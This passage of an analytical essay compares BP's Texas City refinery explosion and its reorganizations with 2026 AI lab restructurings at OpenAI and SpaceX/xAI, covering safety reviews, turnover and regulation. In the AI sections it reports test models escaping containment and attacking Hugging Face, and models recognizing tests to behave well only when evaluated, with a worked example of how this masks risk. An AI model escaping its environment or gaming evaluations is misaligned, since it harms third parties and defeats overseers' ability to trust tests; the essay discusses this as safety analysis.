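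This is good evidence that a new profit-seeking owner does not automatically make work more dangerous. But the benefit may have come from leaving the stock market. Injuries fell more at companies that seemed to have been under pressure to produce short-term results, although the researchers call this interpretation speculative. An earlier draft, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), reported no such decline after buyouts of companies that were already private. BP and Amoco were both listed on the stock market before the merger, and BP Amoco was listed after it, so Texas City could not have benefited in this way.

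In the same study, however, injuries fell less where the new owners replaced the chief executive, which is consistent with the complaints about changing leaders at Texas City. They also fell less after buyouts that left a company with more debt, though the researchers knew the debt levels for only some of the companies. Two of the researchers, Cohn and Wardlaw, had found in 2016 that injury rates at listed companies rise with debt.

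Debt is the closest thing to a budget cut in these studies, because a company has to make its debt payments whatever condition its equipment is in. If both results are right, financial pressure does more harm than a change of owner. However, heavily indebted companies differ from others in many ways, and BP's 25 percent target came from its chief executive, not its lenders.

### Nuclear plants and employee ownership

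Nuclear power stations resemble refineries more than the average workplace does, since their worst accidents are also rare and very destructive. When the United States restructured its electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, applied difference-in-differences to several safety measures and found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the buyers would neglect it. The reactors also generated more electricity.

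The two improvements may be connected. An owner who sells power at market prices loses revenue whenever a reactor stops, so it has a financial reason to keep equipment reliable. But outages also cost the Texas City refinery money, and its managers still put off repairs. One difference is that the federal nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at every nuclear power station, whereas planned federal process safety inspections of refineries were rare. New owners may do better when outsiders monitor them closely.

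The result may also depend on the reactors being profitable. In an article about the study, Hausman (2014) noted that the reactors were aging and some might have trouble staying profitable. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has less reason to maintain it.

A research brief from Rutgers (2024) reports lower injury rates at companies whose employees own shares through a company stock plan. The difference is about as large as the one researchers estimate for unions. The brief acknowledges that safer companies may be more likely to adopt such plans in the first place. If the plans do help, one reason could be that shares give workers an interest in the company's condition several years ahead, which the annual bonus at Texas City did not.

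### Why injury data say little about explosions

Most of these studies count injuries, and by that measure Texas City would probably have looked like a success. The leading causes of injury are falls, overexertion and contact with objects. A new owner can prevent many of these injuries with better lifting equipment and cleaner floors, without inspecting the relief valves.

Even the explosion would have added less to BP's injury figures than one might expect, because all 15 people killed worked for contractors. In the United States, the employer that supervises a worker day to day normally records the injury.

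Researchers could count disasters instead, but there are too few of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a refinery has a major explosion once in 500 years on average and that a change of owner doubles the risk. Solomon Associates ranked 82 American refineries in 2004. If half of them changed hands and researchers followed each one for four years, they would have 164 refinery-years of data:

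expected explosions at the ordinary risk = 164 ÷ 500 ≈ 0.33

expected explosions at twice the risk = 2 × 164 ÷ 500 ≈ 0.66

The chance of seeing no explosions would be about 72 percent at the ordinary risk and 52 percent at twice the risk. Because no explosions is the most likely result in both cases, a study could easily find no harm from a change that had doubled the risk. To expect ten explosions at the ordinary risk and twenty at the higher one, researchers would need 5,000 refinery-years of data, which would mean observing all 82 refineries for about 61 years after they had changed hands.

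Leaks would be better to count than explosions, because they are common and some of them lead to explosions. If leaks at Texas City had occurred at random at the 2002 rate of 399 a year, the annual count would usually have stayed within about 40 of that number, so chance cannot explain the rise to 607 in 2004. A study of leaks at many refineries, before and after they changed owners, could therefore detect a much smaller effect than any study of explosions.

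Comparing leaks across refineries would require every refinery to define a leak in the same way, and even BP did not manage that. Grangemouth's published figure covered only leaks through the body of the equipment, not those from joints and seals.

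## Reviewing a merger for its effect on safety: the method, the rules and the evidence for it

A company can check whether a reorganization will leave safety work undone, even if it doesn't know how often reorganizations cause explosions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed how its changes to personnel, policy and organization would affect safety. The refinery's rules already called for reviews of staffing and organizational changes, and the 2002 study of the refinery's condition had urged managers to do these reviews.

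The American chemical industry's trade association had already recommended reviewing reorganizations and acquisitions for their effect on safety in 1993, and it published a guide to doing so in 1998, the year of the merger. Contra Costa County, California, which has its own industrial safety ordinance, still reproduces that guide with its worksheets and checklists in Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Change* (2024).

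### What a review consists of

Britain's safety regulator set out a method in June 2003 in HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards*. It separates two risks. The new organization may be less safe than the old one, or it may be safe enough but dangerous to get to. A review covers both, roughly in this order:

1. List everyone the change affects and everything they do for safety, including paperwork and emergency duties, with the skill and time each task takes. Staff have to help, because much of this work isn't written down.
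2. Match each task to the person who will do it in the new organization, and look for tasks that nobody has picked up.
3. Add up each person's new workload, including jobs that may fall at the same moment, and work out who needs training.
4. Test the new arrangement against realistic upsets and emergencies. Enough people for a normal day may be too few for a bad one.
5. Plan the transition and decide in advance what must be in place before it goes ahead. Work usually increases during a reorganization, even one meant to reduce staff, because people have to train and write new procedures.
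6. Start measuring things like overtime and maintenance backlogs before the change. Check them again six months to a year afterward, and be ready to reverse the decision.

HSE also advises bringing in independent reviewers, because managers find it hard to be objective about a plan they like or one their parent company is pressing on them.

Amoco's engineering specifications are a simple example of the second step. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the former Amoco refineries kept using them after the merger, but nobody updated them any more. On a list of tasks, "update the specifications" would have had an owner in the old organization and none in the new one.

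In 2007 the CSB asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, for guidance covering mergers, budgets and staffing. The CCPS published general guidelines on managing change in 2008. OSHA's *Management of Change System Guidelines* outlines a process in which a company identifies a possible change, evaluates its effects, decides whether to allow it and follows through on the results. The decision is easy to skip in a merger because executives have usually announced the new structure before anyone evaluates it, and a review that can't reject or delay the change can only describe the risk.

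### The process safety group as an example

In 2005 the refinery's process safety group had a manager and four coordinators. They oversaw the review system for 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year, so each coordinator's share was

1,500 ÷ 4 = 375 changes a year, or

2,000 ÷ 4 = 500 changes a year

A coordinator who worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing but changes would have had four to just over five hours for each one. But the group also led the hazard studies for every unit. The ISOM unit had one every five years, and if all of the refinery's 30 or so units followed that schedule, the group led about six a year. It also coordinated audits, checked major projects before startup and decided which incidents to investigate as process safety incidents.

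Whether these numbers meant the group was overloaded depends on how long it spent overseeing each change. Other people analyzed and approved the changes, while the group managed the database, trained study leaders and tracked unfinished actions. If overseeing a change took one hour, the whole system would have needed at most one full-time coordinator, but at four hours it would have needed three or four, leaving almost nobody for the hazard studies and audits. A review would have had to find out which estimate was closer, perhaps by asking the coordinators to record their time for a few weeks.

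BP moved the group into a shared services department in 2001, when it combined the refinery with four chemical plants. The group's size that year may have been different, but the questions a review should have asked are the same:

| Task | Question before the move | What to measure, starting beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing changes | How many more changes will the chemical plants bring, and who will handle them? | Changes that units make before approval |
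| Leading hazard studies | Who decides which plant waits when two need a study leader? | Studies finished late |
| Tracking safety actions | Whom does the group's manager approach when the refinery misses a deadline? | Share of actions closed on schedule |
| Choosing which incidents to investigate | Will the group still hear about minor incidents on each unit? | Leaks reported, and leaks investigated |
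| Checking major projects before startup | Who can delay a startup, and will that person be at the refinery? | Startups without a completed check |

The question about missed deadlines is probably the most important. After the move, the group no longer reported to the refinery's leader, the person best placed to make a superintendent finish overdue work. A review could have allowed the move only if the group's manager met regularly with that leader. It could also have committed BP to reconsider the move if, for example, the refinery missed its 90 percent target for closing actions two quarters in a row.

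The refinery's closure figures begin a year after the move, so nobody can tell from them whether the move slowed the work. This is why HSE wants measurement to start before a change is made.

More recent British guidance, the Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020), gives moving specialists away from a facility as its example of a large organizational change, because it leaves fewer chances to work together locally. BP may not have moved the group's members, but it changed whom they worked for, and they now had four more plants to look after.

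### What American law requires

Federal law would probably not require a review of that move even today. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from OSHA's head of enforcement to its regional offices, explains that the agency's process safety standard requires a review of a merger, staffing change or budget cut only if it leads to a change in chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities.

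Fairfax gave two examples of changes that a company has to review. One is a cut in the number of operators on a unit, because those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures. The other is a maintenance budget cut large enough that the company must inspect equipment less often. Changes to corporate or administrative staff whose duties have nothing to do with operations or maintenance need no review.

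By this reading, BP would have had to review the loss of a board operator in 1999 and any part of that year's cost cut that altered an inspection schedule. It would not have had to review a change in whom the process safety group reported to, or the appointment of five plant managers in three years, because neither alters equipment or procedures. The memorandum therefore covers the changes closest to the equipment but not the turnover that the Telos consultants thought so harmful. Managers who leave the inspection schedule alone but let the work fall behind have not changed a procedure either. They may be breaking other parts of the standard, but nothing would have required them to review the budget beforehand.

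The CSB had asked for something broader. In March 2007 it recommended that OSHA amend the standard to require reviews of three kinds of change that might affect process safety:

- mergers, acquisitions and reorganizations
- changes in staffing levels or staff experience
- policy changes such as budget cuts

OSHA replied that the standard already covered such changes where they affected the five listed things, and offered the memorandum instead of amending it. The CSB rejected this in July 2013. Its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) gives two reasons: a memorandum is much less permanent than a rule, and a company contesting a fine might persuade a court that the standard had never given it fair warning. The second concern seems justified, since Fairfax's memorandum states that it does not add to the types of change the standard covers.

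OSHA later considered revising the standard on this point, and the CSB welcomed it, ISHN reported. But by March 2025 the recommendation to do so was the only one of the CSB's 26 Texas City recommendations still open, and the CSB still classed OSHA's response as unacceptable, according to its *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. That September OSHA moved the revision to its list of long-term actions, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The revision is still on that list in the 2026 agenda, which means OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action on it within 12 months, the law firm Orr & Reno explained.

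California requires more, but only of refineries. Its 2017 rule requires written procedures for managing organizational change, Insurance Journal reported. *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, from the California Department of Industrial Relations, defines a change to include any alteration in "organization that could affect a process." That definition would plausibly have covered the process safety group's move, although a company could dispute whether such a move could affect a process.

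The *WSPA v. DIR Settlement Agreement* (2025) resolved a 2019 lawsuit by the refiners' trade association over parts of the state's refinery safety rules. Amendments the state proposed in November 2025 would affect who can challenge a reorganization. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025), workers would take part in organizational reviews, but an employer could meet this requirement by notifying them and considering their views. It would not have to accept their findings or wait for an absent representative. The representative would also have to be an employee at the site, while the current definition can include the union itself. The public comment period ended on 15 January 2026, and the department's rulemaking page, *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), still listed no effective date in July.

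### British practice

Britain relies on general duties backed by a regulator that can stop work. As HSE described the law in 2003, operators of major hazard sites had to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Operators of the most hazardous sites also had to submit a safety report and review it whenever a change in the organization could significantly affect their control of major hazards. The authorities could prohibit an activity if they found serious deficiencies.

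The 2003 method itself is not compulsory, but HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* still lists it as core guidance for these sites.

Nuclear operators faced a stricter rule. Their licenses required them to control any change in structure or resources that might affect safety, and to get the regulator's agreement before making the most significant changes. They had to show that they would control the risks during and after the change. If American refineries had had a rule like this in 1999, BP might have had to explain, before disbanding Amoco's process safety group, who would take over the group's work.

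### How many companies do this, and does it help?

Keren, West and Mannan (2002) found that 44 percent of chemical processing companies covered organizational change in their change reviews, a figure the CSB cited. Their survey, *Benchmarking MOC practices in the process industries*, also found wide variation in how companies reviewed changes of all kinds. They attributed this variation to federal rules that set a goal and leave the method to the company.

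The 44 percent figure probably overstates how many companies carried out such reviews. Texas City could have counted among the 44 percent because it had a written policy, even though it generally did not review its biggest reorganizations. The figure is also seven years older than OSHA's memorandum, which may have led more companies to change their policies.

The evidence that reviews prevent accidents consists of individual cases. In 1992, fires at the Hickson & Welch chemical plant in Castleford, England, killed five workers during the cleaning of a vessel that contained unstable sludge. According to HSE, the plant had recently been reorganized, and the job was organized by inexperienced team leaders who reported to an overworked area manager. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites an accident, described by the safety writer Trevor Kletz, that was even more like Texas City. A distillation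 tower overfilled into a flare, which failed and released liquid that caught fire. Kletz blamed staffing changes, cutbacks, retirements and reorganization.

Checking competence and workload could have exposed the problem at Castleford, and perhaps the one Kletz described. But investigators rarely study reorganizations that go well, so these cases do not show how often a review would make a difference. The Grangemouth job cuts are the closest case to a success, since BP assessed their effect on safety and some leaks then became less frequent. BP was also spending heavily on maintenance there, so the assessment may have contributed little to the improvement.

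The best evidence comes from Texas City, where the refinery reviewed the staffing change most closely connected to the explosion. When the refinery combined two board operator jobs in 1999, reviewers recommended an additional board operator during startups and shutdowns. When it added a third unit to the job in 2001, reviewers repeated the recommendation and suggested also requiring a supervisor on shift. By BP's own assessment, running the three units in normal conditions took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, or 88 percent of the operator's time. In one study elsewhere, an upset more than doubled the workload, an increase that one person already busy for 88 percent of the shift could not absorb.

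The refinery brought in a second board operator only for certain parts of an ISOM startup, which did not include filling the tower. The action on supervisors was due by December 2001 and was still open when the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007. On the day of the explosion, the supervisor who knew the ISOM unit left for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit took over.

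A second operator might have noticed that liquid had been entering the tower for three hours without leaving, particularly since the control system showed the two flows on separate screens. This isn't certain, because the level transmitter was giving a false reading and earlier crews had often overfilled the tower too. Still, the reviews had identified two protections that were missing on the day of the explosion. The CSB's claim that reviews would have made the disaster less likely is reasonable only on the assumption that BP would also have acted on their findings.

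### When a review becomes paperwork

A skeptic could say that the refinery already reviewed well over a thousand changes a year, and the reviews did not protect the people in the trailers. In September 2004 a team reviewed a plan to put a double-wide trailer near the ISOM unit. The team correctly recorded that the trailer would be within 350 feet of a process unit, so it had to analyze the danger using a workbook inherited from Amoco. Nobody on the team had been trained to use the workbook, and they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead of an analysis.

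Contractors moved in that November while two of the team's recommendations were still unresolved, which the rules prohibited, and the superintendent never approved the change. Early in 2005 the refinery put nine more trailers in the same area without any review.

Even after a careful analysis, the refinery might have approved the first trailer, because the workbook underestimated how badly an explosion would damage one. BP's other refineries had used a different method since the mid-1990s, and in September 2004 a colleague at Whiting had warned Texas City about the workbook's limitations. Anyone reviewing the merger should have asked who would maintain the workbook and train people to use it. This is one of the few places where the merger may have left a gap in a protection that failed, although nobody knows whether Amoco would have kept up the training.

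People who run these reviews recognize the problem. *Best-in-Class MOC Implementation* (2016), a talk at an industry conference, advised treating a review as a project rather than a form to fill in. This is sensible but hard to enforce, and Texas City's managers could have agreed with it in 2004 without doing anything differently.

Requiring more reviews could also make each one worse, since the same few coordinators would have to oversee them all. HSE recommends matching the effort to the hazard and sending the most significant changes to more senior managers. Mergers and major reorganizations are rare, so examining them thoroughly would add little to a workload of 1,500 or more reviews a year. Examining every employee transfer as thoroughly would add far more work and would probably produce more forms that nobody reads.

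The trailer rules already had a stop condition, so another would have helped only if someone had the authority and incentive to enforce it. OSHA's memorandum partly addresses this by telling inspectors to consider citing a company that reviews an identified hazard and then fails to act in time. But this requires an inspector to visit, and visits to American refineries were rare. The British nuclear rule is stronger because the company needs an outsider's agreement before it makes the change.

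A review also has to reach whoever made the decision. Texas City's managers could have worked out which inspections and training courses the refinery would lose by meeting the 25 percent cost-cutting target, but only executives in London could have changed the target for the whole company. A written review might at least have given the managers grounds to refuse the full cut, as the leader of another refinery did.

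## Press reports, company statements and filings: which mechanisms appear in AI lab consolidations

No inquiry with access to internal records has studied how a merger or reorganization affected safety at an AI lab. The investigators at Texas City had emails, budgets and interviews with hundreds of staff. Evidence of the same mechanisms at AI companies has to come mostly from news stories, company statements and former employees, some of whom spoke just after being fired. This evidence can show that a similar change took place, but rarely that the change made anything more dangerous.

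The comparison is still reasonable because much of what went wrong at BP had little to do with oil. A company in any industry can lose track of who does a safety task. AI developers also employ specialists to prevent rare events, and a good year of ordinary results is weak evidence that those specialists are succeeding.

### Two consolidations in 2026

In an AI lab consolidation, an AI developer merges with another company or combines its own research or safety groups. Google's 2023 merger of its Brain and DeepMind research groups is an early example. The two main cases here are from 2026.

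In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX merged with xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk ran both companies. The AI business changed its name to SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). By October SpaceX had gone public and Musk was arguing for a merger with the carmaker Tesla. *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) reported that he expected closer cooperation on chip design, robotics and software.

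The other case is a reorganization inside OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who also led work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Her new title was vice president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relayed a Wired report. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

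SpaceX's merger is closer in form to BP's purchase of Amoco, but most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI. OpenAI's change is more like BP's 2001 decision to combine the Texas City refinery with four chemical plants, which moved the process safety group under a different boss.

The table rates each mechanism. "Resembles" means that a similar change or pressure is visible, whether or not it did harm, and "unknown" means that there is too little public evidence to judge.

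| Mechanism at BP | OpenAI | SpaceX and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Central safety group dispersed | Partly resembles | Unknown |
| Turnover of safety leaders | Resembles | Unknown |
| Budget cuts | Differs | Unknown |
| Schedule pressure | Resembles | Unknown |
| Easily counted measures displacing important ones | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bad news filtered on its way up | Partly resembles | Unknown since the merger |
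| Inherited systems and standards | Partly resembles | Partly resembles |
| Reorganization without a safety review | Unknown | Unknown |

### The Preparedness team

After the merger, BP broke up the group in Chicago that had written Amoco's process safety standards. The nearest parallel at OpenAI is its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

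The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

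Both accounts describe senior people responsible for separate subjects, but they differ on whether those people still make up a team. A shared boss is some evidence that they do. But such a team's work includes judging a whole model, and some dangers depend on abilities that different specialists assess. A model that is fairly good at both finding software flaws and working unsupervised may be more dangerous than either assessment suggests. Jain could combine the assessments with enough time and staff.

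An example of this danger came some weeks before the end of July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's reorganization probably didn't cause the attack, because the two happened so close together and the attack may have come first. But the attack does show why OpenAI needed someone to look across subjects, and OpenAI was changing who did that at about the same time.

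The Preparedness change partly resembles what BP did, but BP also cut thousands of jobs and left safety largely to each site's leader. OpenAI kept its specialists and can name the person they report to. What happened to xAI's safety staff after February 2026 is unknown.

### Does putting safety inside research make it stronger?

Chen argued for the reorganization on the grounds that safety staff should work within the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Texas City partly supports this. Once the old vent stack was in place, both Amoco and BP found reasons not to pay for a flare. Someone with a say over the design when Amoco converted the unit in 1985 might have got a flare more cheaply. The refinery's process safety group also shows how little specialists can do from outside, since it tracked overdue safety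 actions for years but could not make superintendents finish them.

The objection is that one executive is now responsible for both the progress of research and its safety. BP's business unit leaders were in a similar position, as were the executives above them who made some of the most important decisions about its American refineries.

Glaese's position differs somewhat from that of a BP business unit leader. Glaese has led alignment research, and so already understands the safety work, and may not have a profit target. But BP's managers also knew their refinery's condition. They graded its mechanical availability a "D" five weeks before the explosion. Their bonuses and contracts gave more weight to costs. OpenAI has not disclosed how it judges Glaese's performance or what would happen to a launch date if Glaese's two responsibilities conflicted.

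BP lost the expertise of Amoco's process safety group and the people who had time to write and update standards. The group's reporting line had not been fully separate even at Amoco, where it reported to the executive who ran the oil business. Judging by BP's case, where OpenAI put its safety teams on the organization chart matters less than whether those teams keep their staff and time.

Embedding safety staff probably helps them learn about problems earlier but makes it harder for them to stop a launch that their own boss wants. A company can reduce that difficulty by giving someone outside research the authority to delay a launch. In published remarks, Chen describes a more direct role in launch decisions, though not a veto.

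### Turnover

Texas City changed plant managers unusually often. OpenAI's safety systems team has also changed leaders. Lilian Weng led it until 2024, when she left to help found another AI company. Heidecke replaced her and stayed about two years, and then Jain took over. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that a senior safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July. That executive may have been Heidecke, so it is safer not to count this as another departure.

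By early October, David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, had also resigned, and OpenAI had fired three others who worked on safety. This turnover resembles that at Texas City, which had nine managers in the ten years before the Panel reported, although Heidecke's two years were longer than the average there of about 13 months.

How long a manager stays matters mainly relative to how long mistakes take to show. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models during three and a half years at OpenAI, or about one every 3.5 months. At that rate, a head of safety who stays two years sees about seven launches. The ISOM unit had a hazard study once every five years, and a repair that managers put off could take a decade to cause an accident. An AI safety leader is therefore more likely than a refinery manager to still be in the job when a bad decision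 causes trouble. But some decisions may take longer to do harm. A training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, for example, may pose little danger in that model but serious danger in a much more capable one.

Turnover also removes people who remember why a safeguard exists. After three and a half years, Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP story about an essay he wrote. By the standards of a refinery this is very little experience. Rapid hiring could account for much of it, however. If a company doubled its staff every year and nobody left, the share with at least three and a half years' service would be

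1 ÷ 2^3.5 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. So short service does not by itself show that people are fleeing. BP lost experienced engineers through job cuts and outsourcing, whereas a growing lab can have the same shortage of experience simply because most of its people are new.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI's reorganization contributed to the turnover. Heidecke's departure coincided with the reorganization, but either could have led to the other. Robinson blamed a culture of rapid launches that predated the new structure.

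### Money and time

BP cut Texas City's fixed cash costs by 23.2 percent in its first year. No comparable cut in safety spending is visible at OpenAI, whose critics complain mainly about speed, openness and care. Constantin's article on the Preparedness team reported that OpenAI described its change as streamlining before an initial public offering. A reorganization in which nobody loses a job saves very little, even if it is called streamlining.

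SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team working on Grok Imagine, its tool for generating images and video, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Layoffs from a product team are not evidence of a cut in safety work, and they could even reduce how much safety staff have to check.

As a listed company, SpaceX has to publish accounts, which could eventually show how much it spends on AI. They would be a poor guide to safety, because accounting rules do not require a company to separate safety research from other research. The Baker Panel had the same difficulty with BP, where it found that budgets had no separate category for safety.

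Time pressure is a closer match. The ISOM unit started up with instruments that managers knew were faulty, because the turnaround schedule left no time to fix them. In his July memo, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which created bigger coordination problems for safety than ever before. He was justifying the reorganization, so he had some motive to emphasize this, but a senior executive's statement to staff is still better evidence than a critic's complaint.

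Shorter release cycles can reduce the attention each model gets even while the safety budget grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab increases its safety staff by half and doubles its number of releases. The time available for each release is then

1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75

of what it was, a fall of 25 percent in a year when the company could truthfully report a 50 percent increase in safety staff. BP's defense of its maintenance spending had a similar weakness, because the total rose while much of the money went on equipment that had already broken.

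*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. By contrast, the Texas City refinery restarted Ultraformer 4 after workers had found a thinned section of pipe. The canceled launch shows that OpenAI can put a bad test result ahead of its schedule, but not whether the tests were thorough enough for the launches that went ahead.

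Both companies have also been moving toward going public. Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell more after buyouts of listed companies that seemed to have been under pressure for short-term results. If the buyouts helped by relieving that pressure, going public might increase it. But the finding concerns everyday injuries at ordinary workplaces, so it is only a weak reason for concern about AI developers.

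### Safety tests and the injury rate

BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because the refinery's injury rate had improved. AI developers have no single equivalent of the injury rate, but they test models before release, and good results could reassure managers in the same way.

Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them and may behave differently once people are using them. A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves well in all of those. Then

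measured rate = 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. If a newer model recognized 99 percent of tests, the measured rate would fall by another factor of ten although the model was just as dangerous.

The injury rate measured falls and burns reasonably well but had little to do with explosions. A test that the model recognizes, by contrast, is aimed at the right danger but gives the wrong result. This flaw may be harder to notice, because managers would have no obvious reason to think they were watching the wrong thing.

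A poor measure does the most damage when decisions and pay depend on it. BP's bonus formula included the injury rate but, from 2003, no measure of process safety. There is no public information on how much of an AI executive's pay depends on test results, launch dates or revenue, so the verdict for both companies is unknown. Astra's failure is modest evidence against the worst case at OpenAI, because the test results were bad and managers acted on them.

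A better counterpart to Texas City's record of leaks would be a count of every time a model reached a system it was not supposed to, including the harmless cases. The attack on Hugging Face would correspond to a large leak. As with refineries, the counts would be of little use unless every lab used the same definition. A lab that searched harder for minor escapes would also look worse because it would find more of them.

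### Who can report a problem?

Managers at Texas City knew that fear kept some staff from reporting incidents. BP also combined its safety data, so senior executives could not see how individual refineries were performing. The dismissals at OpenAI raise the concern that staff there may also be afraid to report problems, though the facts are in dispute.

Two of the three people OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent research organization OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. In a joint letter on 8 October, they wrote that communications about the firings had left current employees "afraid to speak," according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

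OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company cited a "breach of trust" and that the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

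Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang wrote that the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. All three denied leaking the concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra that appeared in The Information on 1 September.

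If Wang's account is true, there could still have been a real breach of the rules, because access to a mailbox does not give someone a reason to read it. Korbak's account, if true, would be more serious, because firing the person who deals with the auditor over how he did so discourages the next person from being frank. But OpenAI may have had good grounds for the firings that it cannot publish without exposing the information it says the three mishandled. The letter alone cannot settle this, since both the people fired and OpenAI have an interest in the outcome.

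If employees believe that talking to an auditor is risky, some will say less, even if OpenAI fired the three for something else. The Telos consultants surveyed much of Texas City's staff before the explosion, so their findings about fear and silence are credible. Three former employees' descriptions of a company's mood are much weaker evidence. The case partly resembles Texas City, and an anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff could quickly show whether they hold this belief, which would strengthen or weaken the comparison.

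Complaints became public sooner at OpenAI than at BP. The OpenAI letter appeared about a week after the first report of the firings, whereas Telos's findings stayed inside BP until investigators obtained them after 15 people had died. Public criticism makes it hard for directors to claim later that they didn't know about the complaints.

The best-known complaint about xAI concerns events before its merger with SpaceX. Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok, sued both companies in June 2026, claiming xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. According to *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed a TechCrunch report, he had repeatedly criticized xAI for not prioritizing safety and feared that Grok could encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Kim left in September 2025, five months before the merger, so the merger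 did not cause the firing he alleges. It is not known how SpaceX has treated staff who raise concerns since the merger.

### What a new owner inherits

If the allegations in Kim's lawsuit are true, SpaceX took over an AI developer that had neglected safety, much as BP took over a refinery with overdue repairs and an old vent stack. BP was responsible for what it did about those problems afterward, and SpaceX's responsibility would likewise begin with the problems it found in February 2026 and whether it fixed them. The resemblance is partial at most, because these are allegations and neither company had commented when the story appeared.

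The comparison is less exact because Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI. BP's executives in London were new to Texas City and learned much about its condition from the 2002 study. Musk already ran xAI and had every opportunity to know about its problems, so he cannot plead ignorance as a new owner might. But xAI also did not get one benefit of a change of owner, which is scrutiny by somebody new with no reputation to protect.

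BP also inherited documents that nobody maintained, such as Amoco's engineering specifications. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling the most serious risks from its models, could also go unmaintained. Robinson, who led the drafting, has left, and the Preparedness team's work is now divided by subject, or at least each subject has its own leader.

None of this shows that OpenAI has neglected the framework. Its August statement put one person, Jain, in charge of the specialists, and Jain could easily own the document too. But the framework needs more frequent updating than a pipe specification, because the models it covers change every few months. It lost its main author and the team changed within about three months, which would be a good reason to check whether it is being updated.

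### Did anyone review the reorganizations?

BP's managers at Texas City discussed major reorganizations but generally didn't put them through a management of change review. It is unknown whether OpenAI or SpaceX did better. Britain's safety regulator recommends listing tasks and who will take them over, and neither company has published anything like that, though either could have done such a review privately.

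Chen gave a safety reason for the reorganization, whereas BP gave none for its uniform 25 percent cost target. Giving a reason doesn't replace a review, however. Better coordination might make the new structure safer once it is running, but it doesn't address the transition, when people have to learn new jobs on top of their old ones. OpenAI changed the reporting lines of its safety teams in early July, lost its head of safety systems, and changed the Preparedness team in some way by the end of the month. It was also dealing with the Hugging Face attack over roughly the same period. BP's audit of Grangemouth found that managers there had too many initiatives to set priorities properly. OpenAI could have used a review to consider whether some of its changes should wait.

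A review would also have made the argument over the word "disbanded" less important. It would have listed the Preparedness team's tasks, such as testing for each kind of catastrophic risk, designing containment and advising on launches, and named who would do each one in August. Whether every task had an owner with enough time would matter more than whether the owners still called themselves a team.

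### Robinson's comparison with nuclear power and aviation

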